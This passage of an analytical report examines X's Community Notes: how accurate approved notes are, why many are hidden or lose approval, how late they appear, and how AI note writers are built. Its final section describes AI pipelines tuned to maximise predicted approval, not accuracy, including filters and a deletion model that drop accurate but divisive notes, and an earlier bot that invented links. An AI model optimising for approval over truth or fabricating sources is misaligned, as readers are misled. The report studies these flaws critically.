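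The other large group, 98 notes, contradicts Grok. Either the note or Grok is wrong in each case, and Grok's mistakes could account for all of them. Wack and Warren had the search-based model of Perplexity, another AI company, assess a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a judgment, it disagreed with 15.8% of Grok's "true" verdicts. If Perplexity's model was right each time, about 1,550 of the 9,785 posts that Grok judged accurate were inaccurate. If 7.0% of those received an approved note, the same rate as for other inaccurate posts, about 108 posts would have a justified note.

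The estimate is rough, since Perplexity also makes mistakes and the two models may make some of the same ones. But it means that the 1.6% could consist almost entirely of sound notes or could include dozens of false ones, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

Professional fact-checkers would not settle every case either. Wack and Warren cite Renault and colleagues, who hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. Any measured precision therefore depends partly on who judges the notes, particularly for posts as contested as these.

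The roughly 650 approved notes on inaccurate posts are also untested. A note on a false post can itself be wrong, for instance if it rightly says that a photograph does not show Gaza but then names the wrong city. The study still gives a rough idea of how often approved notes and Grok disagree on the main point. Of about 800 posts with both an approved note and a clear verdict, at most 98, or about one in eight, had a note rejecting a central claim that Grok accepted.

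### Notes that lose their approval

A note can lose its approval because the algorithm recalculates its score as new ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or if its author was verified or had many followers, and less likely if the post was about science or the economy.

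Displaying a note attracts more raters. Ratings per quarter-hour jumped by 39% when a note went public. The jump was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed. After display, contributors whose rating history resembled the note writer's rated the note more favourably, while those with an opposed history rated it more harshly. The opposed group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without this group's later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

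The researchers argue that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic voting than because of poor quality. They did not grade any notes for accuracy. To rule out inaccuracy as the main cause, they rely partly on earlier work showing that the algorithm selects good notes. They cite the Birdwatch evaluation, which graded no notes, and the *JAMA* study, which graded only vaccine notes.

Rerunning the algorithm without a note's harshest critics does not settle the matter either, because removing them tends to raise the note's score whether they are partisan or right. If the first raters missed a mistake, it may come to light only once the note is public and more opponents see it.

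The researchers' view is better supported by their finding that, after display, opposed raters turned against notes that cited high-quality websites. This is hard to explain if those raters were mainly catching bad sourcing. A note can cite a reputable source and still be inaccurate, as Wu and colleagues' 89 notes show, but partisanship probably explains a good part of the disappearances.

Approval also depends on who votes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 20% of raters had cast 80% of them. The most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers removed a small fraction of these raters and reran X's published algorithm, a substantially different set of notes won approval. A note's accuracy does not change when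 a few dozen people stop voting, so something other than accuracy must explain some of the difference between approved and unapproved notes. The researchers did not check whether the new set was more or less accurate.

Because of these changes in status, precision depends on when somebody measures it. Suppose that of every 100 notes X displays, 10 are inaccurate and 30 later disappear. The error rate among the remaining 70 is zero if all the inaccurate notes disappear and 14% (10 out of 70) if none of them do. Either way, X displayed all 10 inaccurate notes to readers.

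The rate of disappearance may have changed since July 2024, when Chuai and colleagues' data end. The March 2025 version of X's ranking guide describes a 30-minute delay before notes are displayed, which should keep some notes from appearing briefly and then vanishing.

### Why the results differ

| | UC San Diego | Wu and colleagues | Wack and Warren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines | 634 approved notes on health | About 800 posts with an approved note and a clear verdict |
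| Period | December 2022 to December 2023 | May 2022 to August 2025 | Requests from January and February 2026 |
| Judge | Evaluators working with a physician and a virologist | GPT-4.1 | Grok |
| Test | Are the note's claims accurate? | Is a source relevant, and does the note represent the sources faithfully? | Is the post inaccurate? |
| Passed | 97.5% | 75.2% | About 81% |

The studies do not contradict each other, because they judged notes by different standards. The *JAMA* team graded accuracy and source quality separately. It found that 7% of notes cited sources of low credibility, such as blogs or tabloids, but a weak source did not by itself make a note inaccurate. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, a note failed if it cited an irrelevant source, even if everything in the note was true. In Wack and Warren's comparison, an accurate note counts against the total if it adds context to an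 accurate post.

Topic and period also matter. The notes Wu and colleagues studied ranged from diets and supplements to public health policy, where evidence is often more limited than for COVID-19 vaccines. Their sample also ran to mid-2025, by which time far more people were writing notes.

Errors by the automated judge may also explain some of the gap. If 97.5% of Wu and colleagues' approved notes were sound, GPT-4.1 would have had to fail about 23% of the sound ones to produce a pass rate of 75.2%. A model that saw one short passage per source could conceivably do that badly, and the students' check of its reasoning might not have revealed it. Testing this would require experts to judge the notes using full sources, without having seen the model's verdicts. Sampling error is too small to matter here, at about three percentage points in either direction.

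Most likely, a large majority of approved notes are right on their main point, while noticeably fewer have sources that support everything they say. Near-perfect accuracy is well supported for COVID-19 vaccine notes in 2023. For health notes more broadly, the best figure from these studies is that 75% passed a check for faithfulness to their sources, which probably understates how many are true.

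Neither figure applies to notes about politics, war or manipulated images, where evidence is often disputed or still coming in. The *JAMA* team and Wu and colleagues graded only health notes, and Wack and Warren's comparison relies solely on Grok's assessments of the posts for the other topics.

The direct grades are also older than the AI note writers. Wu and colleagues' sample ends in August 2025, just before X admitted the first one. With the largest AI writer's share of approved notes at 52%, the precision of everything readers now see is approximately

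$$0.48 \times \text{precision of other notes} + 0.52 \times \text{precision of that writer's notes}$$

Overall precision would be about 97% with an AI writer that is right 99% of the time and about 87% with one that is right 80% of the time, if 95% of the other notes were accurate. Grades for human-written notes, however good, cannot narrow that range.

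## Which correct notes are never shown, and how late are the rest?

About nine in ten notes never appear in public. The rest typically appear 14 to 18 hours after the post, when most of the reposting is over. Many of the hidden notes are poor and should stay hidden, but others are accurate. Low approval rates for notes on elections, war and immigration suggest that readers miss the most corrections on those topics.

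Often there is no note to approve. In Wack and Warren's sample, about three quarters of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate had no note calling them misleading. Ordinary users have been able to request notes since June 2024, but only 17.1% of posts with at least five requests ended up with an approved note, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

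### Too few ratings or too little agreement

A note can stay hidden because few people rate it, or because many do but only one camp likes it. The label "Needs More Ratings" covers both cases. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes that called a post misleading, 11.97% were rated helpful, 2.81% were rated not helpful and 85.22% never got a verdict.

The public data allow a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. By March 2025, 16.9% of all notes had fewer than five ratings, too few for the algorithm to score them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a third of the notes with at least five ratings had fewer than 20.

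More ratings would probably not get most hidden notes shown, though. In the same data, 18.3% of notes with at least 50 ratings won approval, compared with 10.85% of all notes. If every note attracted 50 ratings and then did equally well, more than 80% would still be hidden. Even 18.3% is probably too optimistic, because approved notes are displayed and so attract more ratings. A shortage of ratings may therefore explain roughly seven or eight hidden notes in every 100 submitted. The rest are hidden for other reasons, and they include bad notes as well as accurate ones that one camp rejected.

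The shortage of ratings matters more in small languages. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and 7.76% of the Greek notes won approval. Andreou and Sirivianos calculated that this rate would be 11.68%, slightly above the global rate, if Greek notes attracted as many ratings as other notes. The same adjustment raised the Korean rate from 14.19% to 22.83%. After the adjustment, Hindi was the only one of ten language groups still below the global rate.

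According to Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, X locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created, so later agreement cannot change it. Posts on which some contributors argued that no note was needed had about three times the odds of getting an approved note, perhaps because such controversial posts attract more raters.

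Some notes win approval and then lose it after a campaign against them. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. The influencer asked followers to vote down the note on the claim, and a surge of "not helpful" ratings within an hour removed it. Columbia Journalism Review reports a similar case in which a note lost its approval about a day after a Telegram channel urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to reject it. The bridging algorithm should attribute much of a one-sided attack to viewpoint, but this also pushes the note factor away from zero, possibly past the limit for display.

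### The main political divide

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether political division explains which notes fail, using 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. They refitted the bridging model, which gave each note and rater a position on the algorithm's axis. To interpret this axis, they needed a measure of politics independent of the ratings.

The researchers estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they follow, since people tend to follow politicians they agree with. They used an expert survey of political parties to convert these patterns into left–right positions and attitudes towards elites. Because contributors are anonymous, the researchers compared each note's position with the politics of the account that wrote the post.

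The two measures matched fairly well in all 13 countries studied, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Poland. An account's position on its country's main political divide predicted whether a note on its posts would fall above or below zero on the axis, with an average score of 0.81, where chance is 0.5. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also reflected attitudes towards elites. A note therefore has to win agreement across roughly the same divide that shapes national politics.

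Elections sharpen that division. The researchers used keyword lists to find notes about four elections and compared them with all notes in the same country from a month before each vote to a week after.

| Election | Election notes approved | All notes approved |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

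Over the whole period, 39.0% of American notes about scams won approval, compared with 11.7% on Russia and Ukraine, 6.0% on American politics and 5.5% on Israel and the Palestinians. Accounts differed even more. Among posts with proposed notes, 2.6% of Elon Musk's had an approved one, compared with 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign and 33.1% of those from one popular conspiracy-theory account. The comparison between accounts is less reliable because it omits deleted posts, and authors delete posts with approved notes more often than other posts (33.4% against 15.1%).

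Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation a product of the design because the algorithm works as its designers intended. It requires agreement across the main divide, so a note that splits raters along that divide is not shown, whether or not it is true. X also controls how many such notes are held back, because it sets the limit on a note's political lean and the penalties that determine how much praise counts as viewpoint and how much as helpfulness. With looser settings, X would show more notes on divisive topics, including more that only one side accepts.

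Notes about politics may be worse than other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not grade them, so their approval rates cannot rule this out. However, they found that even among American notes that cited a professional fact-check, only 21.3% won approval. Some of those notes surely misused their source, but it's hard to believe that nearly four in five did.

The think tank's researchers reviewed the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 American election and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X displayed only two. The sample is tiny and the judgments are those of one organisation, but a lack of ratings cannot explain why X didn't show the rest. The researchers found that the other 14 fell short, so plenty of hidden political notes are no loss to readers.

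### Scams are easy, Gaza is hard

More recent figures show the same pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword, using data up to June 2026. The table shows the share of notes approved on each topic and their average distance from the model's political centre.

| Topic | Approved | Average distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
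| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The keywords cover only 21% of notes and favour English, but the differences are large. Whether a cryptocurrency giveaway is real is not a partisan question, so a human or AI note writer who wants approvals has a reason to write about scams rather than elections.

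Notes on Ukraine win approval far less often than notes on technology, even though they divide left and right only slightly more. Andreou and Sirivianos attribute part of this gap to a second axis they added to the model, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes on Ukraine and COVID-19 have the most extreme scores on that axis.

The researchers then looked at notes that barely divided left and right and had at least 100 ratings. X had approved 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. For example, a note that quotes a health agency might win over conservatives and liberals who trust it, but not sceptics on either side. Some of the most divisive notes may be less helpful, since they also had low helpfulness scores, and the researchers leave open whether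 X should display them.

Even within a subject, notes on easier targets seem more likely to be approved. De la Fuente and colleagues found that roughly half of about 27,000 approved notes dealt with culture, lifestyle and other lighter matters. Those about conspiracy theories mostly concerned fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Claims of stolen elections, which have far more believers, were less likely to receive an approved note.

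### False claims about the 2026 midterms

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. On 19 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, NewsGuard reviewed 189 X posts that repeated election claims from its database of debunked falsehoods. By the next day, 13 of them (6.9%) had a note.

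One uncorrected post presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud. It had been up for more than seven months and had over 270,000 views. Another, from a liberal user, showed a doctored photograph of a pro-Trump billboard. The few successes included a note on a post claiming that 30 people in San Diego had illegally registered to vote using mailboxes at a UPS shop. The note explained that the addresses were homes in the development where the shop stands.

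The posts were not a random sample of misleading election posts, because NewsGuard's tracker covered only 27 claims that it had chosen to follow. According to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), the tracker held 382 appearances of these claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them on X. That is about 210 appearances, so the 189 posts were probably most of those NewsGuard had found on X. The published accounts do not give the number of posts with proposed notes, so the failures could lie with the writers, the raters or both.

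Deleted posts could bias the result, because an author may delete a post that receives a note before NewsGuard finds it. The effect is probably small. If authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with a note and 15.1% of the others, as in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, about 9% of the original posts would have had a note.

Earlier tests found better coverage. NewsGuard reported that 32% of popular posts with false claims about the Israel–Hamas war carried a note in October 2023. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, examined misleading posts about the American election. Fortune (2024) reports that 209 of 283 showed no accurate note. De la Fuente and colleagues checked 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and 50 with false claims about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024.

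| Subject | Posts | Share with a note |
|---|---|---|
| Israel–Hamas war, October 2023 | 250 | 32% |
| American election, 2024 | 283 | 26% |
| Attempt on Trump's life, July 2024 | 50 | Just over 20% |
| Hurricanes, autumn 2024 | 50 | 10% |
| American midterms, October 2026 | 189 | 6.9% |

The samples differ too much to show a decline, but in all of them, most prominent falsehoods on divisive subjects had no visible note. The reasons varied. Half of the hurricane posts without a visible note had at least one proposed note, compared with about 15% of the posts about the gunman. For most of the gunman posts, contributors had not written a note for raters to approve.

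Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* found a similar gap in Europe. Of the posts flagged by professional fact-checkers, 11.7% had a note or another label about missing context, and X had taken no visible action on 68.8%.

### The Los Angeles ballot count

Los Angeles held the first round of its mayoral election on 2 June 2026. Soon afterwards, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that none were for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One post had 4.6 million views. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traced what had happened.

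On the night of 3 June, an automated results feed from the Associated Press first added about 24,000 votes to the totals for a group of candidates that included the mayor, Karen Bass, and another challenger, Nithya Raman. Sixty seconds later, it updated the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). But someone had taken a screenshot between the updates, and it spread as proof of fraud.

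The claim was easy to check against the county's results. California's Democratic governor rejected it, and so did Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who said every candidate had received votes in every update. Poynter, a journalism institute, also blamed the data lag in a fact-check.

DiResta downloaded the Community Notes data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, and eight defended it. None of the 60 had won approval. Most of the notes came from people, but AI systems had written 13 without human help.

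NoteTracker, a database run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classed nearly all of the accurate notes as "No Consensus", which means they had enough ratings but the raters disagreed. DiResta concludes that a political faction with a strong motive to believe a claim can in effect veto its correction.

X's AI-powered Collaborative Note tool, which drafts notes for contributors to improve, produced one for the original viral post, which had 2.9 million views. The draft cited NBC News and Wikipedia for the statement that the results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes while others did". This correctly described what news sites had briefly displayed and confirmed that the screenshot was real, but the draft failed to identify the claim based on it as false. Later versions of the note corrected this.

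Raters did not approve the mistaken draft either, so requiring agreement kept a misleading AI note off a viral post, along with dozens of accurate ones. Some raters may have made an honest mistake based on the same evidence, since anyone who had seen the screenshot on a news site had a reason to distrust a note that called the claim false.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and DiResta chose it because the system had failed. Her data also end about a week after the rumour began, when the notes could still have been approved, although by 10 June a late approval would have reached few of the people who had seen the posts. A partisan split is by far the most likely reason the notes had not been approved, but the published figures do not show how each camp voted.

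### Hours to a note

In the mostly human-written system of 2022 to 2025, the median time for an approved note to appear was about 14 to 18 hours, depending on the study. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports a median of 14.3 hours, and de la Fuente and colleagues report 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found a median of 18.1 hours for English-language posts between October 2022 and June 2024. Their average was 61.4 hours because some notes took days.

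Most of the delay comes before anyone submits the note that is eventually approved. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in early 2025, the median approved note appeared 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post but only 4 hours and 47 minutes after it was submitted. For health posts, Wu and colleagues found a median of 10.4 hours to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. AI writers can shorten the wait for a draft, but people still have to rate it.

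These medians cover only notes that received a verdict, so they exclude those on which raters never agreed. Notes can also take longer to appear during emergencies. The hurricane notes took a median of 46 hours, although only about five posts had a note.

Posts spread much faster than this. Chuai and colleagues recorded reposts minute by minute for 36 hours after each post appeared. Posts that later received an approved note got half of their reposts in an average of 6.25 hours. So by the time a typical note appears, most people who will share the post have already done so.

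### What a displayed note can still do

A note reduces sharing once it is visible. Chuai and colleagues matched posts that had an approved note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed when the note appeared. Reposts fell by 62.0% on average over the next 12 hours, relative to the matched posts.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 had an approved note. For each post with an approved note, they combined several posts whose notes were not approved into an artificial comparison post with nearly the same history of views, likes and reposts. After the note appeared, the real post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than its comparison. The earlier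 dates may explain much of the gap between the two estimates, since Chuai and colleagues found that the effect grew over the programme's first 21 months.

The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller. Slaughter and colleagues put it at 11.6% of all reposts, counting those from before the note. The two percentages are linked by how much of the spread is still to come:

$$\text{cut in all reposts} = \text{cut in later reposts} \times \text{share of reposts still to come}$$

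Dividing 11.6% by 46.1% gives a missing share of about 25%, so about three quarters of the reposts these posts would have received without the notes happened before the notes appeared. The next table applies the same calculation to early and late notes.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Share still to come | Cut in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
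| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | About 2% | 0.1% |

The fastest quarter of notes prevented an average of 673 reposts each, while the slowest quarter prevented an average of two, which is indistinguishable from none. Views and replies grew faster than expected after very late notes, so these notes may draw new attention to posts that had stopped spreading. Slaughter and colleagues warn that posts with fast notes may differ from the rest in other ways, so speed may not cause the whole difference.

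Showing notes much sooner could prevent far more reposts. As a rough illustration, suppose that half of a post's remaining reposts occur every 6.25 hours and that a note cuts later reposts by 62%. A note shown after two hours, when 80% of the reposts are still to come, would prevent about half of the total. A note shown after 18 hours would prevent about 8%.

The difference between later and total spread may also explain an apparent contradiction. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team reported a 61% reduction in spread, then found no effect on engagement with misinformation in another analysis. Both can be true if notes substantially reduce later spread but usually appear too late to change the overall figures.

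Views fall less than reposts, by 13.5% after the note is attached and 5.5% overall. People who see the post after that also see the correction, but earlier viewers don't. CCDH (2024) found that misleading election posts had 13 times more views than the notes attached to them.

Displayed notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* compared notes just above the approval threshold with notes just below it, which should be nearly alike except that only those above it are displayed. Authors deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored 0.40 to 0.41, compared with 8.6% of those whose notes scored 0.38 to 0.39.

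### Why agreement takes time

The bridging algorithm can't approve a note until people from both camps have rated it, and raters from one camp may be slow to arrive. A simple vote could approve the note as soon as enough people liked it, whichever camp they came from.

If a rule required five ratings from each camp, a note would need 12 or 13 ratings on average when each new rater was equally likely to come from either camp. It would need about 25 if only one rater in five came from the smaller camp, and about 50 if only one in ten did. At ten ratings an hour, the average wait would rise from just over an hour in the first case to about five hours in the last. X has no such quota, but the effect is similar because a note praised by one camp gains little score until the other camp praises it too.

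Such lopsided crowds are realistic. In the study of disappearing notes by Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, contributors opposed to the note's writer supplied fewer than one rating in ten. DiResta points out that raters come from the people who have seen the post, which can leave too few from one side. The median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's data got 37 ratings, short of the 50 it would need in the most lopsided example, so one-sided support and too few ratings are partly the same problem.

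Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes with longer delays were significantly less likely to reach consensus. Interest in a post fades within a day or so, and the supply of new raters probably shrinks with it.

X could display notes after fewer ratings, but it would then decide more often before the other camp had rated the note, and more notes would probably lose their approval later. X holds newly approved notes to avoid this, which adds some delay.

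## How are AI note writers built, and what are they rewarded for?

An AI note writer is usually a chain of models. One picks the posts, another researches them and drafts notes, and others throw out weak drafts before human raters see them. In the Community Writer, nearly every model trained for the job predicts approval. The system addresses accuracy mainly through the research behind each draft and one check on sources. X also ties each AI writer's daily note limit to its record of approvals, which gives builders a reason to avoid topics where accurate notes usually fail to win approval.

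### Choosing the post

The Community Writer has public code and gets its posts through the same interface as outside AI writers, under the same limits. Miller and colleagues write that how it produces and deletes notes should be "tuned to maximize CRH [Currently Rated Helpful] notes shown on X".

Suppose someone again posts two-year-old footage as last night's bombing, and users ask for a note. The Notable Post Model, a small neural network, estimates the chance that the post will get an approved note from any writer. It uses the post's text, language, age, views, reposts and replies, as well as the account's followers and history of notes. The model was trained on past posts and whether each had received an approved note.

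This training data treats an accurate post the same as a false one whose corrections failed. Posts like those about the Los Angeles ballot count would be negative examples, just as an accurate weather report would. Posts from accounts whose posts usually attract failed notes probably score lower too. The model also gives lower scores to posts that few people have seen, because a note on such a post is unlikely to collect ten ratings.

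The filter matters most in the largest of X's four feeds of candidate posts, where it lets through 17.1% of posts. Before filtering, that feed covered 73.4% of the posts on which people had written an approved note, and afterwards it covered 55.8%. The filter therefore saves a lot of work but removes about a quarter of those posts from the feed. Miller and colleagues do not break that loss down by topic.

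### Drafting a note

Two language models then research the post. Both can search the web and X, open pages and look at images and video. One is Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model with a detailed prompt. Its instructions are to consider whether the post is misleading and whether the errors are serious enough for readers to value a note, then to write a note that is convincing, concise, objective and well sourced.

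CN Grok is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. Its prompt is shorter because the training is supposed to have taught it how to write notes. The prompt also includes links that users suggested when requesting the note. Either model can decline to write a note if the post needs no context or good sources are lacking.

The truth of the claim matters mainly during this research. A model that finds the original broadcast can establish that the bombing footage is old. But no later stage specifically checks that conclusion, and CN Grok's training rewarded notes that people find helpful.

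Each model writes up to three drafts, and a classifier called ClaimOpinion picks each model's best one. X made ClaimOpinion by retraining a small language model from 2019 to predict the tags and final status that human-written notes received. A high score means the note seems to address the post's claim without adding opinion. The classifier cannot open links, so it would presumably give "this footage is from 2024" and "this footage is from 2021" almost the same score, whichever was right.

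### Filtering the drafts

The chosen drafts go through several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors. They say the filters are meant to catch notes that are unlikely to win approval.

The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised version of Grok, trained to predict whether a note will be approved. It has the same research tools as the drafting models, so it may well detect a false statement, but its target is still approval. The Community Writer collects five of its judgments on each note and applies a looser standard when many users have requested a note.

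The Recent Context Rejector compares a draft with the Community Writer's last 100 approved notes and its last 100 failures. It should reject only drafts that repeat a specific pattern from the failures. This prevents the system from making the same mistake all day. However, if several accurate notes on an election rumour have just failed, the next accurate note might match their pattern and be rejected.

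The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to a test of accuracy. For posts with images or video, it compares screenshots of the post with full-page screenshots of the cited sources. For example, if a note says that footage of a bombing is old, the source must show exactly the same footage, and a page about a similar explosion in the same city is not enough.

If a draft fails this check, the model repeats the check three times, and the draft must pass all three. For example, if the model passes a well-sourced note 90% of the time and a badly sourced one 20% of the time, with independent errors, the retries raise the pass rate to 97.3% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³) for well-sourced notes but only to 20.6% for badly sourced ones. One model's repeated judgments of the same screenshots are probably not independent, so fewer well-sourced notes may pass on the retries than this example suggests.

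The check has two large gaps. It does not cover text-only posts, so a note about unemployment figures may not go through it. It also compares the note with the cited page without verifying that the page is accurate.

The table follows posts from the largest feed through the system from 2 to 29 June 2026.

| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
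| Received a draft | 76,787 | 65.9% |
| Had a note submitted | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| Had a note approved | 946 | 10.5% |

Human raters therefore saw a note on only about one in eight or nine of the posts with a draft. The drafts they did not see include wrong ones, unnecessary ones and, presumably, some accurate ones that the models predicted raters would reject.

### Revising and deleting notes

If a submitted note has not won approval, the Community Writer researches the post again after one hour and after three hours. A Revision Rejector blocks the new version unless it adds something useful, such as a better source, or removes something unnecessary. The system also retries some posts that it first processed within 45 minutes of publication, because users may have suggested sources since the first attempt.

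The Deletion Model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and predicts the note's final status. It counts ratings and tags separately for raters on each side of the viewpoint axis and for those near the middle. The Community Writer can delete a note after three ratings if the model is very confident, and applies its normal threshold once the note has five.

Many of these deletions presumably remove notes that raters have correctly found to be wrong or unnecessary. But the Community Writer will also delete an accurate note if its early ratings resemble those of past notes that split the camps. It does this to save raters' time, whereas a contributor could leave the note up in the hope that more raters from the other camp arrive. A failed note still affects X's quota after deletion, because deleted notes count towards the total.

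### How other builders check sources

Some smaller AI writers include a more direct check. Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes the writer behind the first AI-written note to win approval. The search model Perplexity gathers evidence and Claude drafts the note. The program then extracts the cited page's text and has Claude judge whether it supports the note. This works on text-only posts, which the Screenshot Rejector does not cover. But because Claude both drafts and judges the note, it may misread a source the same way twice.

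Young also had to stop the bot from denying events just because a few search results did not mention them. The prompt now forbids notes about a lack of evidence unless the cited source reports that lack.

Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot that covers American politics for Poynter's MediaWise project. An earlier version of the bot invented links. The current version can cite only links returned by a search, and a filter drops any draft in which the model has written a link itself. The bot is also supposed to decline to write a note when a fact-check covers a related claim but not the one in the post.

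Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, separated research from writing so they could audit the evidence. Grok did the research, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading and another 6.9% because the evidence was too thin. The program then checked each draft's length, link validity and ClaimOpinion score.

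Li and Bakker also instructed the research model to look for sources across the political spectrum, so that the notes would be more acceptable to both sides. This might also improve accuracy by finding evidence that a narrower search would miss. On some questions, though, the most reliable sources all lean one way, and then the two aims conflict.

### Predicting the raters

To train or select for approval, a builder needs to estimate a note's score before anybody rates it. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, did this with a simulated jury. Their system combines several unapproved notes on a post into one note that both sides might accept. It works in four steps:

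1. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts, using different selections of the existing notes.
2. For each draft, the system picks a random jury of past raters and predicts how each would vote. The prediction comes from a neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings, which takes in the post, the note, and the juror's leniency and viewpoint.
3. The system converts the predicted votes into a helpfulness score.
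4. It excludes drafts that fail a few rules on language, length and links, and chooses the highest-scoring draft left.

The third step uses the bridging model in reverse. The jurors' intercepts and factors are already known from their past ratings, so the system only has to find the note intercept $i$ and note factor $f$ that best fit the predicted votes $\tilde r_u$:

$$(\hat i_n,\hat f_n)=\arg\min_{i,f}\sum_{u\in\text{jury}}\left(\tilde r_u-\mu-i_u-i-f_u f\right)^2$$

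The intercept $\hat i_n$ is the expected helpfulness score. The system draws each juror's vote at random from the predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely vote. If every juror had a 60% chance of voting "helpful", always choosing the most likely vote would produce a unanimous jury and a score far too high.

On real notes it had not seen in training, the simulated jury picked the highest-scoring note on a post 70% of the time, almost twice the rate of random guessing. De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time.

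The comparison favours Supernotes somewhat, because De and colleagues included only posts where the simulated jury scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above the best existing note. When scored from the participants' actual ratings, the Supernotes averaged only 0.32, against 0.24 for the existing notes. Some shortfall is likely when a system picks the draft with the highest predicted score out of 100, because the model often overrates that draft. The participants may also have differed from the raters whose votes were used to train the network.

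The rules in the fourth step require neutral language without speculation. They also forbid links that the existing notes did not contain, which prevents some invented sources. De and colleagues left checking whether the links support the claims for future work. A Supernote can therefore repeat, in more neutral language, an error from the notes it combines.

### Training on the predicted score

Developers can use a simulated jury to train the model that writes the notes, as well as to choose between finished drafts. Li and colleagues, including Miller, Baxter and Coleman from X, proposed this kind of training in 2025 and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts a standard method in which people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers with higher predicted scores.

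In the community version, the second model would predict how different kinds of raters will rate a note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score and use that as the reward.

Suppose a post claims that a study proves a vaccine causes strokes, and an AI writes two drafts of a note, both entirely true. One says that the study found no such link and that large trials show the vaccine is safe. The other says that the study had 40 participants and did not record strokes. The table uses invented predictions and the same baseline of 0.2 as the earlier examples.

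| Draft | Green prediction | Orange prediction | Midpoint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is safe | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| The study did not record strokes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

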